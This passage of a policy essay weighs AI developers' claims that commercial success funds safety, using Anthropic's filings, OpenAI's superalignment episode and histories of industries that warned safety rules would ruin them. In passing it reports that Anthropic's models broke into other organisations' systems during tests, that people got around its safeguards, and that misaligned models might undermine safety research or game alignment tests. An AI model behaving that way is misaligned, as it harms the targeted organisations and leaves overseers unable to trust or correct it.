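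The safety share fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. By the end, the margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the analysis gives little support for ranking them. It also counted a short blog post the same as a year's research. The analysis left out Anthropic's separate alignment website, where the company publishes much of its safety work, so its true share of safety publications was higher. But all three companies keep secret most of their work on making language models more capable, so a count of publications probably exaggerates the share of their whole effort that goes to safety.

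Headcounts avoid some of these problems. In March 2026 Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. Olson compared investment in their jobs to a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful models. The estimate is rough and depends on who counts as a safety worker, since an engineer who trains Claude to refuse requests for help with weapons is also improving a product. If it is about right, Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people in November was a large increase.

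In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

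Some of the computing power could still have gone to other safety teams after the breakup, and the promise had three years left to run. But OpenAI was not short of revenue or investment during those ten months. ChatGPT was a great commercial success, and Microsoft had invested $10 billion in early 2023. ChatGPT brought in money for computers but also created uses for them that competed with safety research. The episode is good evidence that revenue does not automatically reach safety work, even when a company has made a public promise.

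### Could someone else pay?

Philanthropic funding has been far too small to pay for a frontier model. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, offered about $40 million for technical research. Anthropic now spends that much on computing and infrastructure in about nine hours. That sum could still pay for many research teams that use existing models.

Charitable money may grow quickly, but much of the new money will come from AI companies' shares. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion in charges for a donation-matching programme. If a twentieth of such a sum went to safety research, that $100 million would be two and a half times Open Philanthropy's 2025 offer. A developer's shareholders would then indirectly pay for much of the independent research on whether its products are safe.

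Governments could afford much more. They paid for the International Space Station, which cost more than $100 billion, and for the particle collider at CERN. Britain gave its AI safety institute an initial £100 million in 2023, enough to test other people's models but not to train a frontier model. In 2024, a bipartisan group of US senators proposed that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. That covered AI research in general, and governments have so far spent much less on safety. Still, it is false that only investors and customers can pay for safety work, though they are the ones who have been willing to.

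A law could also require every AI developer to fund safety research. A 5 per cent levy on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone would have raised about $850 million, which a public body could have given to researchers at universities or inside companies. This money would still come from selling AI, so the levy would not satisfy someone who wants the selling to stop. But safety research would no longer depend on careful companies outcompeting careless ones, because all of them would pay the levy.

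### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, which took place in November. On its cover, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This requirement allows Anthropic to give up profit for safety but does not specify how much.

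Outside shareholders cannot vote for a faster pace on their own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. So the founders will largely decide how much money to sacrifice.

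Parekh reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the time it filed and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A company with that much money could spend $5 billion a year on safety research for 26 years without selling anything.

However, Anthropic has committed to spend far more than the cash it holds. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases in an amended filing of 2 November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is almost seven times the June cash figure and about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion per quarter. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could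 trigger defaults on others.

Anthropic therefore needs enormous and growing sales to survive, but largely because of contracts it chose to sign. The commercial-necessity claim is true of a company that already has such contracts, but it cannot justify signing them, because without them the company would not have needed the sales. Each new commitment also adds to what Hughes called momentum. A company that wanted to stay free to stop could ask for contracts that let it cancel or resell the computers, though such contracts would probably cost more.

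Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. The company would accept outside evaluators on its own, but the rest of its plan for pacing would need the whole industry to take part. Five weeks later, Anthropic postponed its next training run without waiting for anyone else, and its shares rose that day. Mowshowitz had also noticed that the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because Anthropic wanted to look like a normal business. A company's statements to investors may therefore be an unreliable guide to what it can afford.

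He also says that "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, is Anthropic's core business plan. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't do this. This is compatible with Amodei's call for legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, since Anthropic would not lose by obeying a law that also bound its rivals. Until such a law exists, though, the company's plan to pay for safety depends on doing what Amodei thinks the law should restrain. The amendment of 2 November warned that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, and a later amendment reported that it had.

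More revenue can pay for more research by AI systems, but it does not make their results trustworthy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", so misaligned models could undermine that work. The company added that it might become less able to measure how well aligned its models are. According to Mills, it also acknowledged that capabilities might advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures.

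Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in a prospectus, because investors may sue over any they leave out. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a disaster is. Some are more informative because they describe things that have already happened. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company admitting that people "have been" able to get around its safeguards, and Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

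### Safety that sells and safety that doesn't

Anthropic also uses safety to attract money. When Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion, it listed safety and interpretability research as the first use of the money, ahead of more computing power and new products. The order does not show how much each would get.

Customers value some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that won't leak its records or delete its files, so a developer can earn back the cost of preventing this. Customers have less reason to pay for research on whether a model five years from now would deceive its makers. Some will go elsewhere because of a safeguard, as the Pentagon did over Anthropic's limits on military use. The prospectus warned that this dispute could lead other customers to delay buying or not buy at all. A company that chose its safety work by revenue alone would do plenty to prevent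 leaks and deleted files, but it would do too little research on future models and would adopt no safeguards that drive customers away.

Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission is therefore important. The Pentagon dispute is strong evidence for it, because the company held to its limits after the government threatened its business. Its decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 is further evidence, although it was then a small company with few investors to disappoint.

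The pressure on Anthropic to accelerate has grown with the company. Andy Matuschak, a software designer, was unpersuaded by Anthropic's 2023 essay because it did not discuss incentives. In *Anthropic*, he argued that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that a company claiming it would resist them needed to explain how. Anthropic's voting structure is part of an answer because it limits what outside investors can demand, but it does not remove the incentives of the people who hold the votes. The founders and many employees own shares, and the company needs a good share price to raise money and recruit.

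A post on the EA Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, summarises a critic's argument that Anthropic has already given in to this pressure. The critic alleges that its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not advance the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. An impression is weaker than a promise, and people can remember the same conversation differently. Still, nobody disputes that Anthropic now competes to have the best model, and its $895.4 billion of commitments would make it hard to return to releasing second-best models.

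### Is influence worth buying?

There is some evidence for the argument's last step, which is about influence. Within three months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a similar framework, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Sixteen AI companies then promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. In 2025, California required large developers to have safety frameworks, with Anthropic's support. Anthropic probably helped bring about these changes, though governments and outside researchers were also pressing for them, and some companies might have adopted policies anyway.

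This kind of influence can also weaken safety. If rivals copied Anthropic's promise to pause, they can now cite its decision to drop that promise as a reason to drop theirs.

Making money can also reduce a developer's influence. In his January 2018 email, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and thought the organisation should try its best to remain a nonprofit to keep that advantage. He wanted OpenAI to give governments unbiased advice, because he had heard that they mistrusted recommendations from companies. Critics of Amodei's proposals for slowing down have since asked whether he wants laws that would suit Anthropic. A nonprofit that made the same proposals would have less access to the people who run the industry, but nobody could accuse it of trying to hold back its competitors.

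### Paying for safety and reducing risk

Even if every step of the argument is true and Marlow's income pays for all of its safety research, Marlow could still be making the world more dangerous. Its products may harm people directly, and its success may make rivals hurry. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's success does this to some extent. Marlow reduces risk overall only if its safety research removes more risk than the rest of the company adds.

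For example, suppose the chance of an AI disaster over the next decade would be 10 per cent without Marlow. By competing, Marlow speeds up the whole field and raises the chance to 12 per cent. Its safety research then cuts that risk by a quarter, to 9 per cent, so on balance Marlow has helped. If the research removed only a tenth of the risk, the chance would be 10.8 per cent and Marlow would have done harm. The two effects cancel out if the research removes a sixth of the risk.

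This comparison still makes Marlow look too good, because it assumes that Marlow's researchers would otherwise have done nothing useful. Suppose that without Marlow they would have worked at universities and public institutes, with weaker models, and achieved half as much. They would have reduced the original 10 per cent by an eighth, to 8.75 per cent. That is better than Marlow's 9 per cent, even though the researchers achieved twice as much at Marlow and its revenue paid for all of their work.

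| | Risk before safety research | Share the research removes | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Marlow, and its researchers do no safety work | 10% | None | 10% |
| No Marlow, and its researchers work elsewhere | 10% | One eighth | 8.75% |
| Marlow competes and pays for the research | 12% | One quarter | 9% |

The figures are invented, and slightly different ones would favour Marlow. If competing raised the risk only to 11 per cent, the remaining risk would be 8.25 per cent. The result also depends on whether rivals use what Marlow discovers. Matuschak asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. One possible reason is that safety methods can also improve their products. Every large developer adopted human feedback, the method used in the 2017 backflip research, because it made models more useful as well as better behaved. But human feedback also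 helped make chatbots a commercial success, which drew more money and more companies into the race. A safety method that spreads because it sells can therefore both reduce risk and add to it by increasing competition.

Anthropic can show that it spends money on safety, and the Pentagon dispute shows that it sometimes gives up money. But Amodei's belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in it depends on his judgement of two things nobody has measured: how much the company's presence speeds up other developers, and how much its researchers would have achieved elsewhere.

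## What happened when earlier industries said safety rules would ruin them?

Companies also make the commercial-necessity claim about safety rules, predicting that compliance would ruin them. We can check such a prediction only after the rule takes effect. Several older industries made similar predictions and then had to comply, so we can compare what they predicted with what happened.

### Leaded petrol

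In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley of General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, a fault that wastes power and can damage the engine. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) quotes a chemist who warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 of "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably settle along busy roads. When the Surgeon General asked whether the makers had considered this, Midgley replied that nobody had done any experiments, but that he expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

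Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant that processed tetraethyl lead died within days, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington.

Frank Howard of the Ethyl company, which sold tetraethyl lead, told the conference that better motor fuels were essential to civilisation and called the additive an "apparent gift of God". He asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Other speakers for the industry stressed that it would save oil. These arguments changed the question from whether lead would harm people to whether America could do without it. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the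 poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

The industry's case depended on there being no good substitute for lead. *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* (Kovarik, 2005) finds that executives falsely claimed there was none. General Motors' researchers knew that alcohol also prevented knocking, and in 1921 Midgley had demonstrated a car that ran on a blend containing about 30 per cent alcohol. But alcohol cost more, and a tank needed far more of it than of lead. General Motors also had less to gain from alcohol, because any distiller could make it, whereas the company could earn money from its patents on every gallon of leaded petrol. The company could truthfully have said that the alternatives were more expensive, but that would have been a much weaker reply to a warning about mass poisoning.

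Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported after seven months that it saw no good grounds for a ban at present. But it warned that longer use might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to continue the research. Ethyl and its own scientists carried out the later studies instead, and found no danger.

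Leaded petrol made up about 90 per cent of American petrol between 1930 and 1976, according to Kovarik. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* estimates that, at its peak, leaded petrol increased the lead in airborne particles by 100 to 2,600 times the natural level. Midgley had expected no detectable lead. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* says leaded petrol lowered intelligence in millions of children and caused early deaths from heart and kidney disease among adults.

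When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to remove most of the remaining lead from petrol in 1985, it estimated the cost at about $600 million a year. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) found that this forecast was about right or too high, and that refiners cut the lead faster than expected. By 1985 many cars already ran on unleaded petrol, so the figure covers only the last part of the phase-out.

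### Cars in the 1970s

Those cars used unleaded petrol because of an earlier rule. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90 per cent within roughly five years. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the law could stop car production altogether in 1975. Public Citizen's *It's an Outrage* (2013) lists a prediction that the law would destroy 800,000 jobs. Public Citizen is a campaigning group that favours regulation, and its list contains only warnings it considers wrong.

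Production did not stop, and most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases. Lead ruins a converter, so these cars needed unleaded petrol. Honda had already shown in 1972 that a small car could meet the 1975 limits without a converter, by burning its fuel differently.

However, the carmakers also won several delays. The full limits on two of the pollutants took effect only in 1980 and 1981, and Congress loosened the limit on the third, nitrogen oxides. The industry was wrong that it could not make such cars, but it may have been right that it could not make all of them that clean by 1975. Nobody can tell how much of the delay it needed and how much it won by lobbying.

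A 1975 law required new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, about twice the 1974 average. Public Citizen's list includes a prediction that this would eliminate 1.5 million jobs. New cars as a whole met the target on time, though General Motors and Ford fell short and the government lowered the standard for the next few years. The American car industry lost about 300,000 jobs between 1978 and 1982, but that period included a deep recession, a jump in oil prices and a surge in sales of fuel-efficient Japanese cars. The Japanese sales suggest that American companies had made too few efficient cars.

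Carmakers resisted safety rules more successfully. When the US government first tried to require airbags or other automatic protection in the early 1970s, they objected that the technology was costly and unready. General Motors showed it could make airbags by selling about 10,000 cars with them between 1974 and 1976, but they did not become compulsory in all new cars until the late 1990s. By 2017, frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States. Early airbags also killed nearly 300 people, many of them children, so the carmakers' doubts about readiness had some basis.

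### Vinyl chloride

In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its Louisville plant had died of a rare liver cancer. They had been exposed to vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. American rules then allowed 500 parts of the gas per million parts of air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, proposed allowing no detectable amount.

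In July, a Hooker Chemical representative testified that the company could not keep its plants running under the proposed vinyl chloride rule and predicted at least 50,000 lost jobs, according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. Public Citizen found a claim that the country would lose up to 2.2 million jobs. The rule protected only 6,500 workers, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, so the claim of 2.2 million makes sense only if the plants closed and the many industries that used PVC could find no substitute.

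OSHA's final rule, in October 1974, set a limit of one part per million, averaged over a working day. This was looser than the proposal, so it did not test Hooker's exact prediction. But the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes* includes an earlier statement that anything below 50 parts per million would be uneconomic, and the final limit was fifty times stricter than that.

Within a year a manufacturer was selling a new "stripping" process that removed leftover gas from the plastic, which greatly reduced workers' exposure. Harrington and colleagues report that the direct cost of complying was 20 to 25 per cent of what OSHA itself had forecast. Some prices rose, but the forecast was too high even after allowing for those increases. PVC remains one of the world's most common plastics.

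### Chlorofluorocarbons

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans used these gases, and DuPont was the largest producer. The company replied that the theory was unproven, but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were dangerous. It also began looking for substitutes.

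The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. When further rules began to look unlikely around 1980, DuPont largely gave up its search for substitutes. It had found some promising chemicals, but they cost more than CFCs and customers had no reason to buy them.

In September 1987, after scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use by the end of the century. DuPont still resisted deeper cuts. In a statement from early March 1988, quoted in the Greenpeace paper *Du Pont*, the company denied that the evidence pointed to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over much of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

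The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported company officials as saying at the time that alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away. ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants* recounts that DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents on new refrigerants by the end of 1989, and that the company sold its first products from this work in 1991. By the end of 1994 it was making eight blends, for uses from car air conditioners to supermarket cabinets. The five-year estimate was therefore reasonable overall, though a little cautious for some of the work.

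DuPont's next prediction was less accurate. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project's record. Less than two years later, DuPont itself chose 1996 as its deadline for ending production. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported that it did so because ozone was disappearing faster than scientists had expected. That is a good reason to accept more disruption, but DuPont is unlikely to have chosen that deadline if it still expected the disruption to be severe.

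DuPont also had something to gain from regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules would give DuPont and a few other producers a better market for new chemicals. A company that expects to sell the replacement has much less reason to fear a ban, so the CFC case is weaker evidence about how other companies would fare.

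### Are these cases typical?

People remember these four cases partly because the warnings were so wrong, so a fairer test compares forecast costs with actual costs across many rules. Harrington and colleagues did this in a study published in 2000, which covered 28 rules, most of them American rules on pollution and workplace safety. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25 per cent of the actual cost. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

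The results are different for cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. Among the 19 EPA and OSHA rules in the 1999 version of the study, forecasts of unit cost were too high for six, too low for six and about right for seven.

Total cost can fall below the forecast because a rule achieves less than planned. If regulators expect 100 factories to spend $1 million each on filters but only 60 comply, the industry spends $60 million instead of $100 million, even though the filters cost each factory what regulators predicted. The other 40 factories are still polluting. Something like this happened with OSHA's 1976 limits on fumes from coke ovens, where spending was far below the forecast mainly because many companies did not fully comply.

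These forecasts came from government agencies, and companies' own forecasts have a worse record. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reviews earlier comparisons, including one by the economist Hart Hodges that focused on industry estimates. All 12 of those estimates were too high, and 11 were more than double the actual cost. By contrast, the White House's Office of Management and Budget found in 2005 that agencies overestimated costs only slightly more often than they underestimated them. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) found many more overestimates than underestimates.

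| Comparison | Whose forecasts | Cases | Too high | Too low | Accurate or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges, 1997 | Mainly industry | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Agencies | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | Agencies | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Morgenstern, 2018 | Agencies | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The comparisons are not independent, since the Office of Management and Budget took nine of the rules in its comparison from Harrington and colleagues. Nine of Morgenstern's ten overestimates come from only two programmes, one on efficient household appliances and the other on loans for sewage works. The result can also depend on the benchmark. Harrington and colleagues count the later phase of America's acid rain programme as cheaper than expected, while Morgenstern counts it as more expensive because power companies did not find the cheapest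 way to comply. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) found 28 studies of 13 EPA rules, but only a few of these studies provide evidence about a rule's total cost.

Simpson also objects that forecasts can be too high in most cases without being biased. If nine rules in ten cost $50 million and the tenth costs $550 million, the average cost is $100 million. A regulator who can't tell in advance which kind a new rule will be, and so forecasts $100 million every time, will be too high nine times in ten but right on average. Simpson tested 18 rules for which he could find comparable figures and could not show that the forecasts were biased. They were often badly wrong, though, ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much.

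Industries have often overestimated the cost of safety rules, which is a good reason to doubt a prediction of ruin. But a rule could still be ruinous, and that possibility matters most to a company worried about ruin.

### Why the forecasts run high

Most cost forecasts assume that companies will use existing technology to comply. Regulators have a legal reason to assume this, because a court may ask them to show that compliance is possible, and technology that doesn't exist yet is poor evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1995 that OSHA was bad at judging what the newest technologies could do. Companies also have reason to base their estimates on equipment they can buy today, because working out a cheaper method takes time and money, and they may never need it.

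A binding rule changes that calculation. Suppose Marlow could meet a testing rule with existing methods for $100 million. It could also spend $10 million looking for a better method, with an even chance of finding one that costs only $40 million. If the rule is certain to pass, the search saves an average of $30 million in compliance costs, so it is worth paying for. If Marlow thinks the rule has only a one in five chance of passing, the average saving falls to $6 million, which is less than the search costs, so Marlow won't search. Its chief executive can then truthfully tell legislators that the company knows of no cheaper way to comply.

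DuPont looked for substitutes for CFCs when it expected regulation, stopped when the threat receded, and filed 20 patents within about two years of the Montreal Protocol. A company's sincerity is therefore weak evidence that its forecast is accurate, because the rule it opposes may be what would lead it to find a solution.

Some of the solutions were simple. American officials estimated that a strict limit on the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Harrington and colleagues report that after the limit took effect, farmers found ways to reduce the contamination and had to destroy three. Power companies that had to cut sulphur pollution found that some older boilers could burn a mixture with 40 per cent low-sulphur coal, though engineers had expected a maximum of 5 per cent. Industry had estimated that cutting this pollution would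 cost up to $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150.

However, compliance sometimes cost less than predicted for reasons unrelated to the rules. Cheaper rail transport for low-sulphur coal also reduced the power companies' costs under the pollution law. OSHA's consultants expected its limits on cotton dust to require $550 million of new equipment, and Public Citizen's *Five Rules That Save Workers' Lives* puts the actual figure at $245 million. But textile companies were already modernising because of foreign competition, and the new machines happened to produce less dust.

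Delay can also make an early forecast look wrong. Harrington and colleagues point out that when an industry's protests postpone a rule, companies gain time to find cheaper methods, and the final cost may be far below what complying immediately would have cost. A 1986 forecast of the cost of cutting CFCs was too high, but after two years of intensive research the EPA produced new estimates that were either about right or too low. A prediction that a rule would be ruinous if it took effect next year can therefore be reasonable, even if the same rule turns out to be cheap five years later.

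### Rules that cost more than expected

Safety rules do not always lead to the new technology that regulators expect. When OSHA limited workers' exposure to lead in 1978, it expected new smelting methods to reduce lead in the air at smelters. The only American smelter using one of these methods went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another method was still not ready years later. Companies mostly gave workers masks and other protective equipment instead, and lead in the air still exceeded the limit in 1994. Many lead producers closed during this period, although a collapse in lead prices was probably a bigger cause than the rule.

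The EPA made a similar mistake when it banned the pesticide aldicarb. It correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use, but these worked much less well than expected, and the agency later allowed aldicarb again in some places. The agency's 1993 limits on coke ovens seem to have encouraged American steelmakers to import more coke. Some of the production then moved abroad, and probably some of the pollution too.

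Morgenstern describes a much larger error. From 2007 Congress required fuel companies to use rapidly growing amounts of biofuel, but the technologies this depended on developed more slowly than expected. In 2013 the price of the credits that companies used to comply rose as much as 1,400 per cent above the EPA's cost estimate. Credit prices are an upper limit on the cost of the rule, and speculation may have raised them, but the typical price was also well above the forecast. The EPA eventually reduced the required amounts.

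A rule that an industry as a whole can afford can still endanger one company in it. In 1979 Chrysler, the smallest of the three big American carmakers, avoided bankruptcy only with government loan guarantees. It partly blamed regulation, because it had to do much of the same engineering as General Motors but could spread the cost over far fewer cars. This argument is sound, though Chrysler also had too many large cars to sell when petrol became expensive. Similarly, a compulsory test that cost $50 million for each AI model could put a small developer out of business, even if the largest developers could easily afford it.

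The record leaves out many predictions that may have been correct. If a company persuades regulators that a proposed rule would ruin it, the regulators may drop or weaken the rule, and nobody finds out what the original would have cost. The rules that economists can study are mostly ones that regulators thought industry could afford. Campaigners have also had good reasons to collect failed warnings of ruin, and few people have looked for the ones that came true.

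### When the product is the hazard

At the 1925 conference, Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, explained why leaded petrol was harder to control than lead in a factory. "You may control conditions within a factory," she said, but she did not see how anyone could control the whole country. Vinyl chloride harmed workers mainly when it escaped, so a company could stop the leaks and keep selling the same plastic. But every car that burned leaded petrol released lead, so the only complete remedy was to stop selling the fuel.

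A company can survive a safety rule if it can give its customers what they want in another way. People who bought air conditioners wanted cool rooms and did not care which gas was inside. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that the Montreal Protocol has ended 99 per cent of world production of ozone-damaging chemicals, yet people still have refrigerators. Drivers similarly wanted engines that did not knock and did not care which fuel additive prevented it.

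AI developers face both kinds of hazard. A rule requiring Marlow to protect its model from thieves, or to check who its customers are, would resemble the vinyl chloride rule, since Marlow could obey it and still sell the model. The history of industry forecasts gives good reason to doubt a claim that such a rule would ruin the company. A ban on selling the model to the public would be more like the ban on CFCs. Marlow might still have a business if it ran the model itself and sold the repairs to software makers, without letting anyone else use the model to search for flaws.

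A limit on model capability would be harder to replace in this way, because investors in frontier developers are paying for greater capability. Customers could manage with existing models, but a developer that had promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing might not survive. The studies of past rules are weak evidence about such a limit, since few of those rules removed what the company was trying to sell.

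AI rules are also harder to check. Inspectors could measure vinyl chloride in parts per million, so manufacturers knew what they had to achieve and buyers of the stripping process could see that it worked. Nobody can yet measure a model's alignment nearly as precisely. A developer under pressure to comply cheaply may therefore invent a better way to pass the test without making its model any safer. The rule would then cost less than forecast because it did not achieve its purpose, as happened with OSHA's rule on coke ovens.

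Companies can invent cheaper safety tests, but they cannot shorten a waiting period fixed by law, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed.

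## Which technologies have been stopped or slowed?

A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI only briefly. People who want a longer halt often hear that nobody can stop progress, which is the broadest form of the inevitability claim. A single useful technology that people could have built but chose not to would refute that claim as a universal law. Whether people could also hold back AI depends on how common such cases are and what made them possible.

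Several researchers have collected possible examples. Grace lists technologies that seem valuable but have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. A company that drops a product because it loses money doesn't count. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) also includes technologies held back by cost, bureaucratic rivalry or mere oversight.

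| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stopped, at least so far | Human cloning; weapons that spread radioactive dust; the American supersonic airliner |
| Delayed | Nuclear power in several countries; cooling the planet with reflective particles; supersonic flight over American land |
| Redirected | Chlorofluorocarbons, which gave way to other refrigerants; early gene-splicing, which moved to weakened bacteria and more secure laboratories |
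| Attempt failed | The 1899 ban on poison gas shells, which did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War; the ban on biological weapons, in the Soviet Union |

Delay is the best-studied outcome. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three cases that his colleague Jeffrey Heninger investigated. One is a proposal for aircraft to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. This might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has done it, partly because nobody knows whether it is safe. That uncertainty remains partly because climate scientists and campaigners have opposed even small experiments.

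Heninger's other two cases are nuclear power and human challenge trials. Safety rules have made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought forward the COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but no company ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines tested by slower methods.

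Korzekwa sees a weakness in all three cases. Most of the enormous benefits would have gone to the public, and it is unclear how much any single company or government could have captured. Pfizer, for example, would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. The cases show that people often pass up chances to benefit everybody, which is weaker evidence that they would give up gains of their own.

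Some of this restraint also did harm. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the US government to developing a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had already agreed to build one, Concorde, and Pan American had taken options on six. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) reports that the aircraft industry and the federal aviation agencies were convinced that supersonic airliners were the next inevitable advance, and feared that foreigners would dominate the market. The research institute that supplied Kennedy's market estimates had found no economic justification for the programme.

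Kennedy said that unsolved technical problems, poor commercial prospects, or too much noise for the public might justify ending or changing the project. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion along a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by exposing Oklahoma City to eight of these sonic booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and about a quarter of the residents polled did not think they could learn to live with the noise.

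Primack and von Hippel conclude that by 1969 all three of Kennedy's reasons applied. Boeing had given up its original wing design as too heavy, and the planned aircraft now weighed more than twice as much as Kennedy had proposed. A review for President Nixon also found that the foreign threat was not materialising, because Concorde might not be viable. Nixon went ahead anyway, saying he wanted America to continue to lead the world in air transport.

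The following May, James Beggs defended the project before a congressional committee. His *Statement of James M. Beggs, Under Secretary, Department of Transportation* (1970) called the supersonic airliner the next step in faster communication, "whether the United States builds it or not". The department expected sales of 500 American aircraft, 270 of them to foreign airlines. It estimated that without an American model, American airlines would import about 300 Concordes by 1990, at a cost of $7 billion.

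By then a campaign against the aircraft was well under way. The physicist William Shurcliff ran much of it from home in his spare time. Richard Garwin, who had led a secret review for Nixon that recommended cancelling the project, told Congress that one of the aircraft would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The House of Representatives approved funding by only four votes. Nixon promised in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* that production would not begin until all environmental concerns "have been thoroughly satisfied". That December the Senate voted against the funding by 52 to 41, and in March 1971 Congress ended the project after the government had spent nearly $1 billion on it.

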